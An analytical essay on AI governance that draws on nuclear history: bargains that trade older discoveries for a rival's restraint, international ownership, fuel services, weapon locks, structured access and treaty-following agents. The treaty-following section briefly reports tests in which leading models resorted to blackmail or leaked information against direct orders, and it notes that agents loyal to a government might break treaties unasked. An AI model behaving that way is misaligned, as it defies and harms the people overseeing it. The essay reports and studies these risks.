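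Any discovery that is new to both states has a probability *θ* of being the breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. A laggard therefore has to catch up before it can win. The breakthrough ends the race, and in every period from then on the state that made it gains *τ* and the other loses *κ*.

Under the bargain, the laggard promises to do no research, which is an activity limit. Each time the leader makes a discovery short of the breakthrough, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

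In Stafford and Trager's example, a period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and one new discovery in ten is the breakthrough. Each period of research brings each state an expected accident loss of 0.25. A discovery's full income, *α*, is 0.9 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. Each state values a payoff next period at 0.95 of the same payoff now, so an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 when it starts. Income from a discovery starts one period after the research, so at the time of the research it is worth 19. For the laggard, a period of research is worth 0.4 × 0.45 × 19, or about 3.4, where 0.45 is half the full income, and it costs 1.25 including the expected accident loss. The laggard would therefore keep researching even with no hope of the breakthrough, and the leader cannot simply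 wait for it to give up.

The table shows how much each side would gain at different gaps. The numbers come from solving the model at these settings. Stafford and Trager plot each player's gain from cooperating and find the same outcomes.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the bargain over racing | Value to the leader of the laggard's restraint | Cost to the leader of sharing one discovery | Outcome |
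|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 12.3 | 9 | Laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 9.8 | 9 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | 8.5 | 9 | Leader withholds |

The cost of 9 is the half-share of a discovery's income that the leader gives up, 0.45 × 20. At a gap of 1 the leader would readily accept this cost, but the laggard would win a race about one time in three and will not give up that chance in exchange for old discoveries. At a gap of 2 both prefer the bargain. At a gap of 3 the laggard would readily accept, but it is so unlikely to win that its restraint is worth less than 9 to the leader. At larger gaps its restraint is worth even less. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect.

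The case for sharing on conditions of use depends, surprisingly, on high stakes. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the bargain and the leader refuses it, whatever the gap between them, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to give something up for safety. The value of ordinary discoveries also matters. If it is low enough, a laggard that is far behind either accepts the bargain or drops out unaided. If it is very high, both sides want to defect and the bargain fails at every gap.

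The bargain may work only within a narrow range of gaps, which is awkward for a policymaker. In this example it works at one gap, where the leader's margin is less than 1, though other settings give a wider range. Nobody knows how to measure a real lead in these units. Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over the nearest Chinese company was around six months in 2025, which could correspond to a gap of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how one defines a discovery. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a lead, but they suggest that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date or release particular milestones on a schedule. The model is better evidence that such bargains are possible than that any particular pair of countries could strike one.

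Two countries whose capabilities are too close for the bargain would need another arrangement. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly back a single laboratory. Neither country would then be ahead, so neither would need to offer the other something in return for restraint. However, each would have to trust the other with the technology.

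### Why not simply pay the laggard?

A leader could offer the laggard money instead of discoveries. A single large payment works only if someone can enforce the contract, because otherwise the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Stafford and Trager reason backwards from the end of the arrangement to show a problem with regular payments too, although these look safer.

While the laggard is paid to pause its research, the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap grows. As it grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one. In some cases the laggard will eventually be so far behind that it would not race even without the payments, and the leader will then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume research shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning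 applies at each earlier point, so neither side agrees to the deal at all.

Sharing discoveries avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. The laggard could rejoin the race next year from the same position as today, so the leader will have as much reason to keep the deal then as it has now. Sharing has this advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In other cases, either both kinds of deal work or only cash does.

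The bargain is self-enforcing because the laggard remains able to race for the forbidden technology. If the leader shared only things that brought the laggard no closer to that technology, the laggard's threat to race would fade, as it does under cash payments. Critics of civil nuclear help object that it leaves recipients closer to a bomb. In the model, that closeness is part of what makes the leader keep its side of the bargain, though it also makes a broken promise dangerous.

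### When one side cannot see the other

So far, we have assumed that each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one state can see nothing the other does.

Suppose first that the laggard can research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing the research, and an accident would also expose it. But if the research goes badly, it loses little, since the leader keeps sharing its older discoveries. Under some assumptions the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader who expects this will not share in the first place. Under others the laggard does better to keep its word, for example when the breakthrough is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. Even without any risk of exposure, the laggard might decide against research, because research is expensive and the leader's discoveries are free.

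If the leader's discoveries are hidden, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has anything new to match. The leader therefore promises to share one older discovery at fixed intervals, whatever happens. A run of bad luck can use up its whole lead and leave it with nothing to send. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal can collapse even though nobody broke it. The deal can still be worth making if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and if each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

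These results weaken the objection that no bargain is possible without reliable inspection. They do not cover the case where neither side can see the other, which may be the usual one between military rivals. The model also assumes that a secret researcher leaves traces, which a careful one might avoid. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need some ability to detect large-scale cheating, and they think large projects would be hard to hide because of the people and equipment involved.

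### How well the nuclear treaty fits

Stafford and Trager offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real case of the bargain. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states, including several that US intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers revised the text from the second half of 1967, and the version that the General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. On this reading, the superpowers made concessions because the objectors were close enough to a bomb to be a concern, and the objectors accepted because they were still far enough from one for the offer to be worthwhile.

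Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever the United States privately intended. Swango's own account supports them on this point, since he records that even the superpowers' allies said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. But the states that objected wanted security guarantees as well as reactors, and the negotiations alone cannot show how much each mattered to them.

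The model differs from the nuclear case in another way. In the model, the leader offers a bargain to avoid losing the race to a breakthrough, and the game ends once someone makes the breakthrough. By 1968, five states already had nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simplified version of their model in which the leader wins at once, and consider the underlying strategy similar. That seems too quick, because a leader that has already won has no prize left to protect, so the calculation in the table no longer explains why it would offer a bargain. The nuclear powers instead feared a world with more nuclear states. That fear could also support a bargain, but showing when would require another model.

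### When the shared technology is the dangerous one

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gives up research, and with it the breakthrough, but may use the older discoveries as it likes. Stafford and Trager assume these are safe for it to have, since the leader has already tested them and no one can turn them into weapons. The agreement therefore limits the spread of a dangerous technology in exchange for unrestricted use of a less dangerous one. Stafford and Trager also set aside any limits on how the winner may use the breakthrough.

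Some AI offers have this form. A country that agreed not to train advanced models in return for medical software would be in roughly the laggard's position. It would not be in that position if it received a large cluster of chips on condition that it trained no model above a set size, because the forbidden training would use the same chips it was given.

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide what they can produce between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each consumes its own goods. If there is a conflict, the consumer goods go into a common pool, and each country's share equals its share of the arms. When the technological leader transfers technology to the laggard, the laggard becomes more productive at making both arms and consumer goods. This enlarges the pool but also leads both countries to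 arm more. The laggard always gains on balance, but the leader may lose.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that conflict is certain and the leader can produce 100. A laggard that can produce only 10 spends all of it on arms, and in the model the leader ends up with about 54. If a transfer brings the laggard up to 100 as well, each country spends half its output on arms and ends up with 50, so the leader refuses. If the laggard starts at 20, the leader ends up with only 42 without a transfer, and a full transfer raises that to 50. But if this laggard can absorb only enough of the technology to reach 50, the leader falls to 37.5 and again refuses. Camacho and colleagues find more generally that leaders are more likely to block a transfer when the gap is large, conflict is likely and the laggard cannot absorb much of the technology.

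They contrast this with a technology useful only for making consumer goods, which the leader is always willing to offer. The possibility of military use accounts for the difference. Their data on patents that crossed borders between 1995 and 2018 are consistent with the model. Where there was conflict (measured by sanctions), a wide gap or a limited capacity to absorb technology, it moved less often from leaders to laggards than between other pairs of countries. However, patents are a rough proxy, and the data cover whether leaders share, not what happens when they do.

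The model does not include promises, so it cannot show whether conditions on use would work, but it does indicate what they would have to do. The leader loses because the laggard puts some of its new productivity into arms. A limit on use would have to prevent that, or at least reveal it early enough for the leader to respond. Checking that the laggard was doing no research would not be enough.

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader punishes a laggard that cheats by ending deliveries. This hurts as long as the laggard wants the next delivery, but a recipient that already has what it needs for the forbidden use loses much less. Reactor suppliers keep a fair amount of this leverage, because reactors need fresh fuel every year or two. Chips work for years without their maker's help, and a copy of a model's weights works indefinitely, so O'Keefe's warning about members who leave with the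 assets applies most strongly to weights.

Closing the gap between the leader and a laggard can be risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A transfer that lets it catch up could therefore remove its reason to wait. Sharing only older discoveries avoids this, provided that those are not already too dangerous.

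That proviso requires a line between safe and dangerous AI, and Hatz and her co-author think there isn't one. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, and verifying that an advanced system is safe remains very difficult. They propose "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until an evaluation finds a dangerous capability that the parties specified in advance. The line would then depend on what a system can do, regardless of which chips were used to make it. Someone still has to choose the capabilities and run tests that both sides trust. A recipient that already holds the weights may also find out that it has crossed the line only after it has the capability.

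Structured access might let a supplier avoid this problem, because a recipient that broke its promise would have no weights or chips to keep. Stafford and Trager mention the possibility in a footnote but do not model it. But the recipient would also learn little about how to build the technology, so it would fall further behind with every discovery the leader made. It would have the same reason to doubt that the leader would stay generous as a laggard that relied on cash from the leader.

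## The case for sharing services while keeping the technology

A country that receives a service but not the technology behind it depends on its supplier's goodwill, unless it owns part of the supplier. Five consultants to the US State Department proposed shared ownership of this kind for atomic energy in March 1946, seven years before Eisenhower's speech. People usually call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

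### An international owner for the dangerous work

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to design a system of inspection, and in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they explain why they gave up on it as the main safeguard. Work on atomic power and work on atomic bombs are the same for most of their course, so inspectors would have to establish what the operators intended to do with their product. By one estimate, guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would have taken 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search effectively for a plant that used a process they had never heard of. Scientists with that much knowledge would not want a policing job. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong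 reason to start secret work of its own.

Barnard and colleagues still wanted inspectors, but proposed to give them far less to inspect by taking dangerous activities away from nations. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives would therefore belong to an international Atomic Development Authority. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under some supervision, operate power reactors that consumed fuel without making more.

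This replaced a limit on the purpose of an activity with a limit on the activity itself. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation regardless of where the ore is going, which the consultants called a "red light".

The Authority would own all nuclear fuel and lease it to reactor operators. Its scientists would inspect the reactors while visiting as research colleagues. The leased fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it useless for a bomb until someone separated the two. Barnard and colleagues thought a country might need two or three years to turn the contents of one power reactor using this fuel into a small number of weapons.

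Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible. This is true of plutonium, since bomb designers can work with almost any mixture of its isotopes, but it is too strong a claim for uranium, because a country without an enrichment plant cannot easily turn ordinary reactor fuel into bomb material. Leased uranium is therefore fairly safe until the reactor has made plutonium in it.

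The Authority's own plants would also have to be in some country. The consultants wanted to spread them among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, rival countries would have plants on theirs.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, punishment for violators, and no Security Council veto to protect them. In his speech, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued for haste because a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months. International ownership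 would therefore have shortened the breakout time of any country that hosted a plant, although it would also have made forbidden work easier to recognise.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. His plan preserved the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. Each government was asking the other to go first. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until a late stage, while the Soviet Union would have opened its territory at the start. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their atomic progress and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both before Washington decided whether to keep playing.

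Much of the public argument was about the veto. Delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Wallace thought it was pointless, because once a state had broken the treaty, the others would be free to act, and even go to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules.

The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables in which Stalin approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection. But in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many officials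 in Washington were no more willing to give up the American bomb, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better negotiating would probably not have saved the plan.

So nobody found out whether an international owner could have provided security. The episode does show how hard it is to set one up once a rival wants the technology for itself. The Soviet foreign minister denounced the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. This was partly propaganda, but ten of the commission's twelve members had voted with the United States, so the Soviet government could expect to lose votes in the Authority too. Under shared ownership, a country still depends on the supplier if other countries control the supplier's decisions.

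### Reactor fuel as a service

Later suppliers kept the idea of providing fuel without fuel plants but dropped international ownership. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish a reactor at Bushehr in Iran that a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. Under an agreement in February 2005, Russia would supply the fuel for ten years and Iran would return the used fuel, so that the plutonium in it left the country. The United States had opposed the reactor for years but stopped once Russia secured this condition, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*.

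A supplier can track fuel fairly easily. World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor* reports a first load of 163 fuel assemblies and 17 spares, and Russia can count how many come back. It can also withhold the next delivery. But used fuel has to cool at the reactor for some years before anyone can ship it, so the customer always has some plutonium on its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant* reported that critics of the deal feared Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, break its agreement with Russia and process the used fuel. Iran would have needed a reprocessing plant to do that.

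Under a lease, Russia would clearly have still owned the fuel, but it sold the fuel to Iran. The Iranians argued that the fuel was therefore their property and that Russia would have to pay to get it back. Russia's nuclear minister agreed (Kudrik (2003), in *Russia to buy back spent nuclear fuel burnt in Iranian reactor*). DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005) reports that Tehran had at first refused to return the fuel at all.

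Russia's foreign ministry hoped for more than the return of the fuel. When deliveries began, it said that Iran would not need an enrichment plant in the medium term and could suspend enrichment, but Iran continued. A supplier can meet a customer's need for fuel without changing the customer's wish to make its own, whether that wish comes from pride, an interest in weapons or fear of a cut-off. Still, the offer made Iran's enrichment harder to explain as a way to fuel Bushehr. Turning down a good substitute gives outsiders some evidence about a country's motives, though the evidence is weaker if the country has reason to expect sanctions.

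The IAEA set up its fuel bank to ease the fear that a dispute with one supplier could shut down a reactor. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, suitable for making fuel for a typical power reactor, and the IAEA describes it as a last resort for members that cannot buy fuel by any other means. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets criteria that its board has approved in advance (IAEA (2017)). A customer must have, and comply with, a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material.

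But the IAEA states that the bank does not affect its members' right to their own fuel plants, so customers do not have to give up enrichment in return. This probably made the bank easier to agree on but less effective at limiting the spread of enrichment. The bank's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019. Perhaps the bank reassures its members, or perhaps the market has met their needs. The bank holds one reactor's worth of fuel, which would not do much for a country with a dozen reactors.

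### Locks on shared weapons

The United States has gone further with its own nuclear weapons by building the limit on use into the device. By the end of the 1950s, several European allies had aircraft ready to carry American bombs, under American guard. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 worried that a single guard might be all that kept an allied crew from a usable weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered coded locks for American weapons in NATO's European forces.

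The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions shut down after too many wrong attempts. The ally provides the aircraft and the pilots, and the United States keeps the code. The ally cannot detonate the bomb without American consent, so the United States does not have to judge the ally's intentions or catch a violation in time. The lock does less against someone who takes a bomb and has time to dismantle it, because the plutonium or enriched uranium is still inside.

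The code also restricts an ally's use of an American bomb but not the American president's. An ally that relies on a locked weapon has to trust that the president will release it when the ally is in danger, even if that exposes American cities to attack. France doubted that a president would take that risk and built its own bomb.

### AI models behind a service

There are several ways to share AI's output while keeping the technology. A developer can run its model as a service, or several states can own the developer together. A state can also hold the model itself but run it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) built to refuse whatever a treaty forbids. These arrangements differ in what a supplier or treaty partner can observe and what it can still do after something goes wrong.

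| Arrangement | What the supplier or partner can see | What it can stop | What a theft or seizure gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel supplied and taken back | Assemblies delivered and returned | The next delivery | Fuel that still needs enrichment or reprocessing |
| Locked weapon with an ally | The weapon's location | Detonation | Bomb material |
| AI model run as a service | Accounts, requests and answers | Any request or account, at once | The whole model, if the thief gets the weights |
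| Jointly owned AI developer | The developer's work, if each owner has staff inside | Training and service, by the owners' vote | The whole model, if the thief gets the weights |
| Treaty-following agents on a state's own machines | Little without inspection | Nothing directly | The state already has the weights |

In the debate over what AI researchers should publish, *Structured access* (2022) presents the service as an alternative to publication. Publishing a system shows people how it works, while a service lets them use it without learning how to build it. The owner can also correct a fault for every customer at once, which it cannot do with copies it has given away.

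The owner does not see what customers do with the answers. A group that splits a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces and sends them from different accounts may escape notice. Customers can also collect answers in bulk and train their own model to imitate them, so a service slows the spread of a capability but does not fully prevent it.

Monitoring requests can also deter customers. A foreign ministry will hesitate to send its secrets to a company that reads them, especially one under another government's laws. If the supplier promises not to read requests, it loses most of the service's safety advantage over a sale, but if it insists on reading them, the customers with the most to hide will use another model. Since anyone can download a fairly capable model, the supplier can impose only those conditions that customers will accept in exchange for better performance. Customers must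 also consider the risk that the supplier will cut them off.

Critics of structured access object that it centralises power in the hands of AI developers. *Structured access* disputes this link and recommends finding ways to make systems transparent enough for accountability without revealing trade secrets. That would help, but outsiders would need the authority to demand such transparency. A service on its own leaves the holder of the weights, like the holder of the codes, free to use an unrestricted version while every customer gets the restricted one.

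This approach depends on keeping the weights private. The owner may not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less in the inventory than the records show. After a theft, the owner cannot see how the thief uses the model and can withhold only later models and help. The thief still needs chips to run the copy, which is one reason for interest in putting locks and meters on chips.

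### A jointly owned developer

An AI version of the Atomic Development Authority would train the most advanced models and supply the models' services to its members. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with just two owners, the United States and China. The consultants' best argument from 1946 applies well to AI. If only the joint developer may do very large training runs, anyone else's very large run is a violation, so nobody has to work out its purpose.

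Other parts of the 1946 plan fit AI less well. Barnard and colleagues were hopeful largely because uranium was indispensable. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could have been obtained from clay or iron. AI chips are not as common as clay, but companies already use them for many kinds of ordinary work. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades and used it in only a few places, whereas private companies develop most AI and have deployed it around the world. An international owner today would have to take over the leading part of an existing industry, rather than the handful of plants it would have taken over in 1946.

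Spreading the facilities among the members would not work as it was meant to for reactors. A government that seized a data centre holding the weights could gain the joint developer's entire model, whereas seizing one of the Authority's reactors would have gained it only that reactor. An insider could also copy the model without any visible seizure, so the other members might never get the warning that Barnard and colleagues expected from an open act of aggression.

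Barnard and colleagues also wanted the Authority to know more than anyone who might evade it, so they gave it sole charge of research on atomic explosives. On the same principle, a joint AI developer would be the first to build whatever its members most feared. Whoever controlled it would have more power than any company now selling AI services. Barnard and colleagues saw that the Authority would have to answer to the United Nations and to individual countries, but left the arrangements to be worked out later "with extraordinary care and ingenuity".

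### Agents that refuse what a treaty forbids

Joint ownership is one way to bind a supplier, and treaty-following AI is another. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where these would break a designated treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on a partner's critical infrastructure, for example, a military agent would refuse an order to launch one but still do its other work. The proposal extends earlier work by O'Keefe and others on agents that obey domestic law.

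Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. An agent built only for loyalty does none of these things, and it may break a treaty unasked if doing so seems to help its government. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, so even an honest government would struggle to make its promises believable. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did.

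The idea could also help a country that depends on another country's AI services and doubts that the supplier will keep sharing them. If AI agents did much of the supplier's government work and refused to help break the sharing agreement, the supplier would find it harder to abandon its promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such commitments could become nearly irrevocable. This is the only arrangement described here that would build a limit on the supplier's own use into the technology itself.

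Maas and Olasunkanmi present treaty-following AI as a proposal and leave open whether it is feasible. Agents would have to interpret treaties soundly, perhaps with a special tribunal for disputes, and resist hijacking by outsiders. They would also have to be reliable, but Maas and Olasunkanmi report tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked information, often against direct orders.

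Even a reliable agent would not solve the problem Barnard and colleagues raised about national programmes. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect treaty-following agents to reduce the need for intrusive inspection, but a partner would still have to know that the agents in use were the ones it had examined, and that the government was not running others that ignored the treaty. A permissive action link works because the ally does not have the code, whereas a government that holds its agents' weights could train the refusals out of them. Its partners could prevent this by keeping the weights on servers they controlled, but the government's armed forces would then depend on machines that a rival could watch or switch off.

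## The case for rules on use that bind every holder

Denying others AI, sharing it in exchange for restraint and selling it as a service all require the owner to withhold some part of it. Several writers doubt that anyone can do this for long with a technology that has so many users and purposes. They would rather forbid the most harmful uses for all countries, strong or weak, and prepare defences against anyone who breaks the rules. Few of them hold the whole position. Some care mostly about defences and others about rules for armed forces, and several would also keep some limits on spread.

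### Why rationing may fail

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel needs an ingredient nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but chips meet it less well because they are smuggled and China is trying to make its own. AI also has uses in almost every industry, so a country that goes without it loses far more than a country without reactors.

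The same commentary's third contrast is that one crude bomb transforms a country's standing, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A supplier therefore gains less by keeping a rival slightly behind. This assumes that AI has no threshold comparable to the first bomb. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be one, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Anyone who expects such a threshold soon, as MIRI does, has little reason to accept the contrast.

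In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates two aims of limiting spread. A government may want to restrict the most advanced systems at any given time, which need huge computing clusters. Or it may want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from terrorists. The second aim gets harder to achieve every year because the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

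She writes that work which needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Better algorithms alone would not achieve that. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate the MIRI team cites, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would still need about 1,100 two years later. Laptop owners can catch up sooner by running published weights instead of training their own model. How long they take to catch up therefore depends partly on what companies publish, which governments could regulate.

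Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the drawbacks of such regulation would be too great. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a government serious about keeping an ability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and would end up licensing releases. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. But a model that helped someone start a pandemic would be a stronger reason for restriction than encryption,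 which at worst helped criminals to hide, even if the restriction lasted only months.

### Defences, and the time to build them

Toner would use the months or years between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its general availability, a period she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defenses. Once tests show that a leading model can help novices make a known pathogen, governments know roughly what is coming. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. They can prepare for cyberattacks by training the people who run power grids and getting the newest models into defensive software first. Toner offers these measures as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. She would also lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier and by delaying open releases, so she accepts a temporary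 limit on spread but not an indefinite one.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already made resilience their overarching answer to catastrophic risk. Their later essay adds evidence from software security. Fuzzers, which feed software odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing, so they could use fuzzers more effectively than attackers could.

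Organisations without a security team are less likely to benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also argue that AI will change the labour market slowly, because organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new tool, and they note that an attacker can skip this process. A hospital can't, so the delays that protect its clerks' jobs also slow improvements to its defences. Resilience also needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has provided little of this so far.

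Some attacks may have no adequate defence. Emery-Xu and colleagues call technologies that permit such attacks destruction-dominant. They think that if AI makes such technologies available, it is probably imperative to keep them in few hands, especially where a small group could use them.

### How earlier treaties drew the line

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. States of that period did not try to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine. They restricted particular products and uses, such as exploding bullets and submarine attacks on merchant ships, and Lamberth and Scharre think states could do the same for AI. (They also support controls on chips for China, so they do not regard the two kinds of limit as alternatives.)

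| Agreement | What it forbids | How it draws the line | How members check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Gas and germ warfare | By the act of use in war | No inspections |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit or on the moon | By place | Observation of launches, visits to moon bases |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or keeping germ weapons | By purpose | No verification provisions |
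| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Most US and Soviet missile defences | By number, location and type of base | Each side's own intelligence |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | By purpose | Declarations and international inspections |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using lasers designed to blind permanently | By the purpose of the design | No inspections |
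| US–China statement, 2024 | Giving up human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | By who decides | Nothing agreed |

A rule on use can be too narrow. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically legal. The Geneva Protocol closed this gap by banning any use of gas in war. However, its members could still make and store gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that they would no longer be bound if another country broke the agreement, so in practice they had promised not to use gas first.

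The two later conventions ban the weapons themselves and define them by purpose. The biological convention forbids agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The chemical convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount suit that purpose. A water company may therefore keep chlorine, but an army may not put it in a shell. This kind of definition also covers substances that nobody has made yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, many of them predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The chemical convention already forbids making any of them as a weapon, whereas a fixed list of chemicals would have missed most of them.

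Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention apply the same ban to every member. But someone still has to establish what a member's materials are for. Under the chemical convention, inspectors compare the amounts at declared plants with what a peaceful user would need. The biological convention has no equivalent inspections, partly because defensive and offensive research look so alike.

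Software makes compliance harder to check. A weapon with forbidden software may look the same as one without it, and its owner can install an update after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating something visible instead. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous, and states worried about collisions could agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels. Both would be activity limits used in place of a purpose limit. The drone ban would also deprive armies of some drones that nobody had objected to.

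### Promises about military AI and the talks of 2026

So far, governments have mostly made political statements about military AI. The United States committed to human control over nuclear weapons in a 2022 policy review and issued a declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023. Lamberth and Scharre expect such statements to influence other countries' views without constraining what they build.

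In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed in a joint statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. An AI system that sorted warnings and recommended a response would be compatible with the statement as long as a person made the decision. The difference matters in practice because the US military's plan for joining up its command systems, including nuclear command, relies on AI to analyse incoming information, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Neither government could easily tell how far the other's officers relied on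 AI advice.

At talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, before the statement, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A country that denies a rival chips may therefore find it harder to agree with that rival on rules of use.

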